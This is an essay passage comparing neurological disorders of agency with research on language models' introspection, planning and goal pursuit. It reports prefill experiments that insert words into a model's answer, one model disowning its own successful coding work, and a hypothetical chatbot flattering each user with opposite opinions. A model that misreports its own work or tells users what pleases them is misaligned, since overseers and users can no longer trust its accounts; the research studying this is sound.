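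This woman's left hand also disturbed her right hand while she washed and dressed, which is typical of the callosal form. The forms often overlap. Moghib and colleagues seem to have counted one 77-year-old woman twice, once as a posterior case and once as a frontal one. *The Role of White Matter Disconnection* (Pacella, Ricciardi and colleagues, 2021) describes BG, a 71-year-old woman with damage towards the back of her right hemisphere. Her left arm floated upwards, as expected with such damage, but it also grasped objects and moved as if to block her right hand.

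Moore and Fletcher (2012), in *Sense of agency in health and disease*, reserve "anarchic hand" for people who know that the hand is theirs but cannot control it. They use "alien hand" for people who deny that anything is wrong with a weak or paralysed limb, and who may insist that it belongs to someone else. Most case reports, however, call both conditions alien hand syndrome, so we cannot tell from the diagnosis alone whether a patient disowned the movement or the hand itself.

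### Using whatever is in view

People with utilisation behaviour use objects simply because they are there. A patient may put on a pair of spectacles lying in front of him, then put a second pair on over the first. The French neurologist François Lhermitte told one patient he was in an art gallery, and the man began to look at the pictures on the walls and comment on them. Lhermitte called this environmental dependency syndrome, because the surroundings seem to determine what the person does.

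Some people with an anarchic hand use objects in a similar way. Moghib and colleagues list a 72-year-old woman whose right hand put food into her mouth even when it was already full. She experienced this as happening against her will, whereas people with utilisation behaviour, according to Moore and Fletcher, accept what they have done without question and give superficial explanations when challenged.

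### How the movement starts

One explanation is that the brain has two systems for starting actions. A medial system, near the midline of the frontal lobes, starts actions that come from a person's own plans. It includes the supplementary motor area and the anterior cingulate cortex. A lateral system, further out on the side of the brain, starts actions in response to the surroundings. The medial system normally restrains the lateral one, which is why most people can walk past a door handle without turning it. If damage weakens the medial system, seeing or touching an object may be enough to set off a skilled movement.

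This explains grasping better than a hand that undoes the other hand's work. Researchers usually attribute the callosal form to a loss of inhibition between the hemispheres. When a right-handed person puts a plate on the table, the left hemisphere normally keeps the right hemisphere from starting a competing movement. Damage to the corpus callosum can remove that inhibition.

Neither explanation obviously covers BG, whose damage was not in the areas that would explain several of her symptoms. Pacella and colleagues traced the fibres in her brain and concluded that some of these symptoms came from surviving regions that had lost their connections. They also note that many patients recover within days, before a full examination, so published cases may make the three forms look more distinct than they are.

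*Alien Hand Syndrome* (Schaefer, Heinze and Galazky, 2010) reports brain scans of one patient during willed and unwilled movements of the same hand. The patient, WH, was a 75-year-old man with a degenerative brain disease. He could no longer serve at table tennis because his left hand would not release the ball. The hand also grabbed his face and gripped harder when he tried to pull it away.

The researchers needed movements they could produce on cue. When they pushed WH's left hand slightly away from his body, it immediately moved back without his willing it. His right hand did not react. They pushed each hand every two seconds in blocks of 16 seconds, and in a second experiment they asked him to bend and straighten each hand deliberately.

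Both kinds of left-hand movement activated the primary motor cortex, which sends commands to the muscles, and the precuneus, a parietal region that other studies link to the sense of being in control. Only the unwilled movements activated the right inferior frontal gyrus, which helps hold back actions. The researchers suggest that WH was trying to stop his hand. If so, this activity was a reaction to the movement and does not explain what started it. The supplementary motor area was active only during the willed movements, which fits the two-system account.

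These results come from one patient, and a small push back is very different from grabbing someone's face. The researchers compared the unwilled movements with pushes to the healthy hand, and the willed movements with rest, but did not compare the unwilled and willed movements directly. A region could therefore reach statistical significance in only one comparison without differing much between the two kinds of movement.

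### How people know that a movement is theirs

The sense of agency is the feeling of causing and controlling one's own actions. According to the comparison model, the brain predicts how each movement will feel and look, then compares the prediction with the sensory feedback. The movement feels like one's own if the two match, and seems to have an outside cause if they do not. This could explain why an unplanned movement feels foreign, since the brain would not have predicted it in the usual way.

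The comparison model may also help to explain an unusual recent case. *Alien Hand Syndrome Following Pontine Hemorrhage* (Demir, Karakuş Dilbaz and Memur, 2026) describes an 86-year-old man who had a bleed in the pons, part of the brainstem, and had largely lost the sense of where his right arm was. The arm floated upwards, competed with his left hand for objects and rubbed the bedsheet when his attention was elsewhere. He said that his hand moved on its own and that his arm felt like three loosely connected parts, "like a puppet". The researchers hypothesize that poor feedback from the arm disturbed the comparison between his intended and actual movements.

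However, people can feel that they have acted when there is no movement to compare. Moore and Fletcher cite a 2009 study in which Desmurget and colleagues electrically stimulated the brains of seven patients during surgery. Stimulating the lower parietal lobe made patients feel an intention to move, and a stronger current made them believe they had moved when they had not. Stimulating part of the premotor cortex made patients move without noticing.

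Moore and Fletcher propose that the brain combines several cues and relies most on the ones that are usually accurate. They base this on a formula for combining information from different senses, in which the weight of cue *i* is:

*w*ᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) / Σⱼ (1/σⱼ²)

Here σᵢ² is the variance of cue i, so a noisier cue gets less weight. Suppose the internal signal of an intention has a variance of 1 and the sight of the hand moving has a variance of 4. The internal signal then gets a weight of 0.8 and the sight of the hand 0.2. If damage raises the variance of the internal signal to 16, the weights swap, and the person relies mainly on what they see.

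Expectations also affect whether people feel that they are causing a movement. In 1853, Michael Faraday used force sensors to show that people at séances were pushing the tables they thought spirits were moving. Moore and Fletcher acknowledge that the evidence for their proposal is mostly indirect, but the proposal covers cases like Desmurget's that the comparison model does not.

### Why these patients disown the movement

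Moore and Fletcher use their account to explain, speculatively, why people with an anarchic hand disown its actions while people with utilisation behaviour defend theirs. Both groups see and feel their own hand handling an object. People with an anarchic hand still know what they were trying to do, so they notice that the movement conflicts with it. People with utilisation behaviour may have lost access to their own goals, and so notice no conflict, accept the movement as theirs and make up a reason for it. Moore and Fletcher compare this with choice blindness, in which healthy people defend a choice they did not make.

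The same idea may explain why P.S. invented a reason. His task was to point to pictures, so his left hand's choice did not conflict with anything his left hemisphere was trying to do. The researchers' question about the shovel also implied that he had a reason. By contrast, the man with the thief hand was trying to put money down when his left hand took it back, so he could tell that he did not want the movement without knowing what had caused it.

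Both men had a damaged corpus callosum, so that damage alone cannot explain the difference. Moghib and colleagues also mention a patient whose left hand, after a surgeon cut her corpus callosum, uncontrollably did the opposite of her right hand. If conflict explains the difference, split-brain patients should disown a movement that interrupts what they are doing but explain one that fits with it. Researchers could test this by flashing commands for both kinds of movement to the right hemisphere.

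People with an anarchic hand are more reliable about whether they willed a movement than about what caused it. One 81-year-old woman thought her hand was possessed. Another patient said that his hand seemed to anticipate him, making a movement before he felt the desire to make it. In his case, "I did not do that" may have meant that he became aware of the intention too late.

These patients therefore keep much of their self-attribution but lose some unity of agency, because the hand's movements do not serve the same aims as the rest of the person's actions. This does not make the hand a second agent, since a hand that grips whatever touches it may be responding to each object without pursuing any result. The thief hand is a better candidate for goal pursuit because it reversed several different actions. To test this, we would have to block its first attempt to take the money and see whether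 it tried another way.

### Putting a word in a model's mouth

A user or researcher can write part of a model's answer for it, which is called prefilling. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey used this to test whether models can tell which words are their own. He showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but prefilled the answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident, it usually replied that it was an accident.

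Lindsey then repeated the test with concept injection, adding the pattern of activity for "bread" while the model processed the sentence. This made the model more likely to describe "bread" as intended. In the two examples he describes in detail, the model also generated a made-up reason for thinking of the word, though in one of them it then retracted the reason as too strange.

He tested 50 random pairs of sentences and words at five injection strengths. Injecting the concept after the prefilled word, during the question about whether the model had meant it, did not have a similar effect. He also injected an unrelated concept before the word, to check that the disturbance alone was not responsible. The effect was strongest when he injected the matching concept slightly more than halfway through the model's layers. It was larger in Opus 4 and 4.1 than in the other models, though many of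 them showed it to some degree.

Lindsey concludes that the language model checks the word against what it had been preparing to say. In the comparison model of agency, the brain also checks against an earlier prediction, but it checks sensory feedback rather than a word. The injection results are similar to those of Desmurget and colleagues. In both experiments, researchers artificially produced something like an intention, and the patient or model then claimed an action it had not performed.

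In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found a similar effect in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. When a model with assistant training is asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, it tends to settle on a particular food before it writes its first word. The researchers sometimes made the answer begin with "Haggis is". They then asked the model whether someone had prefilled the beginning.

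Next, they replaced the model's stored activity for the question with its activity for a different question, which asked it to describe haggis. Before the replacement, the model gave a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 to the correct verdict that the answer was prefilled. Afterwards, this probability fell below 0.01 for four of the five topics tested, and to 0.16 for the fifth. When the model had chosen its own topic, a similar replacement made it wrongly report a prefilled answer at some point in the procedure for all eight topics.

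The effect occurred even when the researchers replaced the activity only after the model had finished its answer, so the model seems to make the comparison when asked about the answer, not continuously as it writes.

### What else could explain the disowned word?

A model could disown "bread" without consulting any earlier intention, by rereading the sentence and judging, much as an outside reader would, that "bread" is an unlikely response. Lindsey's injections are evidence against this, because they changed the model's verdict without changing the text. But an injection might also change how the model interprets the sentence. If the sentence now seems related to bread, the word is a more natural response, whether or not the model had planned to say it.

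This objection is stronger against the haggis experiment. The stored activity for a question includes information about what was asked. If that activity now represents a request to describe haggis, the model could judge an answer about haggis appropriate and one about pizza foreign just by comparing the answer with the question. Lindsey's own experiment is somewhat protected from this objection because he also measured whether the model could still copy out the original sentence.

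In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's earlier experiment on injected thoughts with large open models. They found that the models could detect that something unusual had happened but could not reliably identify it, and often made up a common, concrete concept instead. A model might similarly disown "bread" because it detects something unusual, without any record of the word it would have said. But this does not explain why Opus 4.1 accepted the word more often when the matching concept was injected than when an unrelated one was.

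Models are also much worse at recognising prefilled text that fits its context better. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted fluent answers that contradicted a model's usual preferences, for instance by favouring blockbuster games over indie games. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing these answers in only 9 to 35 per cent of cases, depending on how they were inserted, though it never denied writing an answer that was its own. Its detection rate could be much higher with more explicit warnings and instructions.

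Models also relied on superficial clues, such as writing style and hidden formatting tags. Some were more likely to claim programming work as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 denied having done most of its own successful programming work. A model that denies authorship of nearly everything will be right about inserted text, but this does not show that it can recognise its own actions.

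The patient's own brain moved the anarchic hand, whereas somebody other than the model wrote "bread". The model is more like a healthy person whose arm someone has pushed, and who has to work out afterwards whether the movement was their own.

### Is a prompted model like a patient with utilisation behaviour?

Lhermitte's patient began to comment on the pictures after someone told him that he was in an art gallery. Language models also respond readily to a suggested situation. A model told the same thing would probably comment too, and might describe paintings that do not exist. It may also make up a reason to justify an action, as people with utilisation behaviour do.

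But a model is usually supposed to follow its prompt. Someone who puts on spectacles because an optician asks them to does not have utilisation behaviour. The patient's behaviour was abnormal because nobody had asked him to wear the spectacles, and the second pair served no purpose.

A model's usual preference can also influence what it writes when the text in its context points the other way. When Wang and colleagues replaced a whole earlier answer and then asked Opus 4.5 for its final choice, it often went back to its usual preference, though in many other cases it followed the inserted answer. In 28 per cent of cases, it went back to its usual preference and then, when asked, did not disown the inserted answer.

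The explanation of utilisation behaviour also assumes that the patient once had a medial system that could hold back triggered actions, and that damage has left them without full use of it. A model that follows irrelevant cues may never have learned to ignore them. Its response to instructions does not show whether the explanation applies, because words can influence patients too. *Verbal-Cue Rehabilitation Exercises Are Effective for the Mixed Callosal-Frontal Variant* (Matsuyama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2024) describes the treatment of a 62-year-old woman who had an anarchic left hand and a compulsion to use tools. Therapists pointed out the unwanted movements whenever they occurred, and within about a year she could consciously control the hand. The study had no control group, so she might have improved anyway.

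A better test would give a model a tool irrelevant to its task, such as a calculator when it has to edit a poem, without suggesting that it use the tool. If the model kept using the calculator even though this did not help it edit the poem, its behaviour would be more like putting on the second pair of spectacles.

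## Whether language models pursue goals

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, a text map of a maze and told it to reach a goal square one step at a time. In some mazes, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door that blocked the way. In others, the key was there but had no use, which makes the setup close to the calculator test.

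| Maze | Use of the key | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked door | Opens the door | 100% | 100% |
| No door | None | 98.9% | 17.0% |
| Two equally short routes, key on one | None | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two routes, no key | – | 75.5% | – |

When the door was removed, the model left the key alone in 83 per cent of runs, so it was not simply using whatever was in view. But 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it towards the key. The prompt's explanation of keys and doors may have hinted that it should pick the key up. When there were two routes, the model usually took the one with the key, but this is weak evidence of distraction because the routes were equally short. The difference in success in that test could easily be due to chance, because there were only about 100 pairs of runs.

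Arghal and colleagues suggest that the goal in the prompt competed with something the model had learned in training, since keys usually matter in games. The model's behavior may therefore have had more than one source.

### Goals from the prompt and goals from training

The strong claim is that language models resemble the patients and so have no controlling agent. This claim assumes that nothing in a model sets aims. To test that assumption, we need to separate several things that people call a model's goals.

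A user who asks for the cheapest train to Leeds gives the model a goal in the prompt, and that goal normally ends with the conversation. Training can also give the model a lasting disposition, such as politeness or a habit of giving short answers. A disposition is not necessarily a goal, because a model can be polite in every conversation without adjusting its actions to achieve any result.

A goal that the model kept across contexts would be a different case. Suppose a model recommended one railway company to a user planning a holiday, left a rival's cheaper fare out of another user's search results, and praised the company in a third user's school essay. Its methods would vary but all benefit the same company, although nobody had asked for that.

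Most of the experiments below concern goals given in a prompt, so they can show that a model pursues a goal without showing that it has lasting goals of its own.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The clearest evidence from inside a model comes from a test with poetry. The researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 also gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

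Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, although a model could write such a line by choosing each word as it came and looking for a rhyme only at the end. The "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison.

The researchers then changed these features to see whether they affected the line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into a sample of 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases, often changing the whole line to fit it. After a first line about the moon's "gentle light", it would normally have written "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

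This is goal pursuit on a very small scale, since the model chose its words to reach a particular ending and chose different ones when the ending changed. The request for a couplet required a rhyme but did not specify "rabbit", so something in the model set that aim.

However, the researchers found such features in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their method may have missed some features.

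Results from other models are mixed. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, studied three families of open models at more than ten sizes. In all three families, they could read the coming rhyme from the model's activity at the line break. But when they replaced that activity to test whether the models used it, only Gemma-3-27B depended on it. *What's the plan?* reports that researchers could steer the rhyme in advance in many models.

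These findings are compatible if a model can follow an inserted plan but does not usually make its own. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* supports this explanation. It counts something as planning only if the same representation causes both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it, as when a model writes "an" because "accountant" is coming. By this standard, models often choose a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead. Models, especially larger ones, plan more when they are steered towards a word.

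### Reading a map inside the model

Arghal and colleagues also looked for internal signs of a goal. They trained a separate small network to reconstruct the maze from GPT-OSS-20B's activity. This network identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly, and its best estimates of the model's and the goal's positions were off by less than two squares on average.

The researchers could then check whether a wrong move made sense given how the model represented the maze. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were correct on the reconstructed map. If the model was acting on a faulty map, many of its mistakes came from wrong information about the maze, not from a failure to pursue the goal.

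That figure is hard to interpret on its own because, in an open maze, two of the four possible directions often lead towards the goal, so some mistakes would fit the map by chance. The model's moves also matched the real maze slightly better than the reconstructed map (about 87 per cent against 82.5 per cent), so the map is an imperfect guide to what the model was using.

A second network predicted the model's next moves from the model's activity. It got the first move correct up to 66 per cent of the time and all of the first five correct up to 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. This accuracy may reflect a plan, but knowing only that the goal was far to the right would also help predict several moves to the right.

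The rabbit experiment provides stronger evidence than the maze experiment because changing a few features at the right moment changed the line. In the maze experiment, the researchers could alter the model's choices only by replacing its activity in every layer at once. They showed that the model contained information about the goal, but they could not determine how the model used it.

### How long a task a model can finish

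A rhyme takes one line and a small maze a few dozen moves. Other researchers have measured how models do on much longer tasks.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. The horizon refers to how long the task takes a person, not how long the model works. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025.

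The 27-hour figure is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The rate of growth changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would put the 27-hour horizon between about 12 and 62 hours, and even 12 hours is a long task.

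A programming job that takes a skilled person three days can rarely be done by following a fixed list of steps. When code fails its tests, the programmer has to find out why and try something else. A model that does this until the tests pass is adjusting its actions to bring about a result, like the commuter who takes a detour when her road is closed. However, the time horizon does not measure how often a model makes such adjustments, so it is only indirect evidence of goal pursuit. A model might also finish a long task because it already knows most of the solution.

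Models do worse when success is hard to define. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that AI agents did worse on messier ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of them useful. The failure alone does not show whether the models were trying to produce something useful but lacked the judgement, or settled for something that looked like an evaluation.

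### How much of its ability a model uses

To separate effort from ability, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compared what a model achieved with what it could have achieved. Their measure is:

*goal-directedness* = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*₁ − *R*₀)

Here *R* is the model's average result, *R*₀ is the average result of choosing at random, and *R*₁ is the result we would expect if the model used its abilities fully. A score of 0 means the model did no better than chance, and a score of 1 means it used its abilities fully, even if the result was poor.

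In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but the readings were noisy. Suppose that choosing two blocks at random gives a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and that a model with the same measuring skill could reach 18. If the model's towers average 17, it scores (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67.

To estimate *R*₁, the researchers asked the model only to measure a block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers built by someone who made errors of that size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest.

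The study tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all since overtaken by newer ones. Most did not fully use their abilities, particularly when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task.

Two runs by Gemini 1.5 Pro show how uneven this could be. In the first, it measured four blocks once each, then remeasured the two that seemed tallest. One of them now gave a much lower reading. The model kept measuring both until it had four readings of each, then built the best possible tower. In the second, where the task was to build two towers of equal height, it measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them.

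In another task, each action had a 20 per cent chance of turning into a random one, and the environment sometimes added an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very highly. This is a fairly direct test of goal pursuit, because a model that only recited a sequence of moves would soon be moving the wrong blocks.

The score has weaknesses. If a model is also careless when measuring is its only task, the researchers will underestimate its ability, and its score will be too high. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks need less goal-directedness than long ones, which is plausible but may not always be true. A low score may also arise because developers trained the model to finish quickly or keep its answers short, which could conflict with measuring blocks carefully.

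The wording of the prompt also affected how fully a model used its abilities. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. But the models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, so this tendency seems to be partly a lasting disposition. A model can be persistent in general without having a goal of its own, just as a hard-working employee may work equally hard for any employer.

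### Errors that do not add up to an aim

If a model had a stable goal different from the one its users intended, we would expect its mistakes to lean in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether they do by running models at least 30 times on each question or task. They split the errors into two parts:

*error* = *bias*² + *variance*

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. The researchers define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance.

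Suppose a shop needs 100 cans of drink. A model that orders 120 every time has a squared bias of 400 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A model that orders 80 half the time and 120 the other half is correct on average, so it has no bias. Its variance is 400, so its incoherence is 1. Both models are always wrong by 20 cans, but only the first consistently orders too many.

Hägele and colleagues tested language models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. The difficulty of the questions does not fully explain this, because longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones, although accuracy was similar.

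Larger models were not consistently more coherent. Within the Qwen3 family, they were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, although that trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced incoherence, but a program cannot average actions such as sending an email.

The researchers conclude that advanced models are more likely to fail unpredictably than to pursue the wrong goal consistently. Models that fail unpredictably could still be pursuing a goal. An archer whose arrows land all around the bullseye is aiming at it, even though all of her error is variance and none is bias. A second experiment supports this reading. The researchers trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which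 suggests that the models learned what the target was sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

Incoherence is also a share of the remaining error, so it can rise while the total error falls. This result does not contradict METR's finding that models can finish longer tasks.

Inconsistent answers to questions about a model's own preferences are better evidence against stable goals, because these questions have no correct answer for the model to miss. When Hägele and colleagues asked Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it responded differently in nearly every sample. If a person gave a different answer each time someone asked whether they wanted to move house, we would doubt that they had a settled wish. Claude Opus 4.5 was more consistent in the prefilling experiments and often, though not always, returned to its usual preference. Some preferences may therefore last across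 conversations, but a few sentences of text can change them.

### Does predicting behaviour show that a system has goals?

Some philosophers would say that the maze and block experiments already show that these models have goals. Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. We take this stance towards a chess program when we expect it to protect its queen, even if we know nothing about its code. Dennett thought that if such predictions are reliable across a wide range of behaviour, the system really does have beliefs and desires. Philosophers call this kind of view interpretationism.

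An interpretationist can credit a model with one goal but not another. If we assume that GPT-OSS-20B is trying to reach the goal square, we can predict most of its moves, including its detour to fetch a key that opens a door, but not its detours to a useless key. If Sonnet 4 answers a question about disconnection differently almost every time, we can't predict its answers by assuming a single preference, so an interpretationist has little reason to think it has one.

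Behaviour can also fit more than one goal. A model that aims to help people and a model that aims to please them will act alike unless the truth is unwelcome. Arghal and colleagues examined the model's internals partly for this reason. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask both whether language models have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act.

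Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, considers people's reasons for speaking. They ask a question because they want to know something and believe that the other person may be able to tell them. The rabbit experiment shows that a later word can help explain why a model chose an earlier one, but this falls far short of showing that the model wants to tell somebody something.

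Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider the view that models only transmit what people have written, as a photocopier does. They argue that this view can explain how new text has meaning, because the meaning may come from the human text it is based on. It is harder to explain in this way how a model could introduce a name for something that no earlier text was about. One solution is to credit the model with intentions, since a librarian who introduced such a name would intend it to stand for that thing.

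*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) rejects that solution. It argues that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain kinds of intention, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. Even if this is right, it doesn't show that models lack goals. A dog that learns to open a gate is pursuing a goal without meaning anything by it, and a model might do the same when it repairs a program.

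Another objection is that a model loses nothing if it builds a bad tower, whereas an animal starves if it doesn't find food. A model also has no body to keep alive, and a goal from a prompt usually disappears when the conversation ends. These differences make it less likely that a model has lasting desires like an animal's. But someone playing draughts with a stranger on a train may try to win even if they have nothing to gain and will forget the game by evening. The experiments show that some models choose and adjust their actions to bring about a result, which is enough to count as pursuing a goal. They do not show that models have desires, if a desire must be lasting and matter to the one who has it.

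In the maze and block experiments, the researchers set the main goal, and the model chose smaller aims that served it, such as measuring a block again. An employee likewise decides how to do a job that someone else has assigned. The claim that nothing in a language model sets aims is therefore false for these smaller aims. The evidence that a model sets large aims of its own is much weaker.

### Which clinical comparisons this rules out

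The woman who learned songs from the radio is a poor comparison for a model that works with tools. She showed no sign of ever trying a different phrase when one failed, whereas Gemini 1.5 Pro took more measurements when a reading was unexpected. The comparison may still suit a base model completing a proverb, because the strongest evidence of goal pursuit comes from models that had further training.

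Utilisation behaviour may describe some of these models' lapses, but it too fails as a general description, since GPT-OSS-20B usually ignored the useless key. People without brain damage have similar lapses, as when someone goes to the kitchen for scissors and comes back with a biscuit.

A comparison with hypnosis fits the evidence on goals better. In *Automatic minds*, Riva, Wiederhold and Mantovani (2025) argue that both hypnotised people and language models can behave in complex, goal-directed ways without being aware of their intentions. They also claim that models lack the supervisory system that steps in when a person's habits are not enough, and that the user's prompt temporarily takes its place. But Gemini 1.5 Pro corrected its course in one run without any new instruction. In the other, it wrote that it needed more measurements but did not take them. This looks more like unreliable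 supervision than none at all. Riva and colleagues also say that models can monitor themselves to some extent, though with poor calibration.

Patients who act on false memories also pursue goals, so the evidence does not rule out comparing language models with them. It also does not rule out comparisons with split-brain patients or people with an anarchic hand, which depend on whether one set of aims governs everything the system does. The experiments did not test this, because they gave a model one goal at a time. A model could pursue each goal well even if its aims in one conversation worked against its aims in another.

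## What could count as one agent in a language model

Suppose two people ask the same chatbot at the same moment whether their town council should close the high street to cars. One mentions that she runs a shop there, and the chatbot replies that closing the street would be a mistake. The other mentions that he cycles to work, and the chatbot tells him the council should go ahead. A person who gave both answers would seem two-faced. Whether anything has contradicted itself depends on what we count as the agent, and there are at least five candidates.

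The trained weights are the same in both conversations, so if they are the agent, one agent has given two incompatible opinions. It may still have only one aim, like a flatterer who agrees with both sides of a quarrel. "The weights" must also mean one particular version, because, as Lin notes, fine-tuned versions of the same base model can behave differently.

A running copy is the model's weights loaded onto a particular group of chips. It is a poor candidate for a single agent because one copy usually handles many people's requests at once, and successive messages in one conversation may go to different copies. The shopkeeper and the cyclist could get their first answers from the same copy and their second answers from different copies without noticing.

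If each conversation is an agent, the shopkeeper and the cyclist talked to two agents who disagree, and neither agent contradicted itself. If the persona is the agent, one character expressed a different opinion in each conversation. The last candidate is a team of copies that exchange messages. The copies answering the shopkeeper and the cyclist are not a team, because neither receives anything the other writes.

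The test for unity of agency can help us choose. Suppose the cyclist adds that he has just bought a car park on the high street, and the model changes its answer to suit him. If it did the same with every user, a single aim of pleasing people would explain all its answers, and the weights or the persona would be a better candidate for the agent than the conversation. If the opinion in each conversation stayed the same whatever the user revealed, we would have more reason to count two agents, one for each conversation.

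### Many possible characters

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan describes what chatbots do as role play, in which a model can play a distribution of characters at once. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to think of an animal for them to guess, and it replies that it is ready. It may not have settled on an animal. If the user asks for the answer, then goes back to the same point and asks again, the chatbot may answer hedgehog the first time and horse the second. Each new line of the conversation narrows the range of characters that fit. The shopkeeper's remark narrows it in one direction and the cyclist's in another, so no single character has to have changed its mind.

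One objection to describing a language model as role-playing is that role play needs a player. An actor playing Hamlet has aims of his own, such as getting home after the show, but it is unclear what would correspond to the actor in a language model. Shanahan does not dismiss the subject for this reason. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), he asks whether any conception of consciousness could fit language models, and notes that Aquinas studied angels in philosophical detail.

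Assistants also appear less undecided than the animal example suggests. In Asvin G. and Lindsey's haggis experiment, the model tended to settle on a food before it began to write. Shanahan's description may therefore fit base models better than the assistants most people use.

### The conversation as the agent

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He uses the prefix for systems whose behaviour we can interpret as if they had beliefs and desires, whether or not they have minds. He identifies the quasi-agent with a thread, a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than with the abstract model or the hardware. An online shopping basket is also a virtual entity, and it remains one basket even if many servers store and update it.

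On this view, the shopkeeper and the cyclist are talking to two quasi-agents. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that this concentrates on the mechanics of the interaction and leaves out phenomenology. The omission matters more for a theory of minds than for a theory of aims. Both kinds of theory have the difficulty that threads don't have clear boundaries. A user can go back and rewrite the third message, which creates two conversations with the same beginning. Some products also carry notes from one conversation to the next. Claudius used such notes to run its shop, so it is hard to say whether its month in business was one thread or many.

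The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks no single agent is present throughout a conversation with a chatbot. In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), he warns that chatbots create a powerful illusion of a lasting companion or assistant. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, quote his main argument, which is that one step of a conversation may run in a data centre in Vancouver, the next in Virginia and another in Texas, with only the text connecting them. Birch compares this to seeing a different doctor at every appointment. Detailed notes would help the new doctor but would not make her the same person as the old one.

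Keeling and Street reply that a second copy of a model differs from a second doctor because the copy has exactly the same dispositions as the first, while the new doctor has her own memories and habits. We can add that a copy given the text of a conversation can recompute the internal activity the first copy had when processing it, apart from small rounding differences. A doctor could not recreate another doctor's brain activity from any set of notes.

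Birch also points out that many models use a mixture of experts, in which only some sub-networks are active at a time. But these models usually switch between sub-networks from one token to the next, even when a single copy writes the whole answer. Activity also shifts between parts of a person's brain as they speak, and we don't conclude that a new person has taken over.

Keeling and Street argue that the character in a conversation really exists and has a mind. They rely on Dennett's interpretationism, so their case depends on what best predicts the conversation. They start with two friends playing Dungeons & Dragons, Roberta as a ruthless queen and Callum as a bard. We can predict much of the game from what the queen wants, and at least as much from what Roberta wants. Roberta's wants also explain why she sometimes stops playing to argue about the rules. In this example, therefore, only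 the two players have minds.

They think a chatbot differs because there is no mind behind the character to do Roberta's job. The user isn't simply imagining the character either, because two users who disagree about it can test their predictions on the chatbot. In the film *Cast Away*, the castaway Chuck befriends a volleyball called Wilson, whose character he does imagine. If Chuck's brother joined him on the island, the two men would have no reason to agree about what Wilson wanted.

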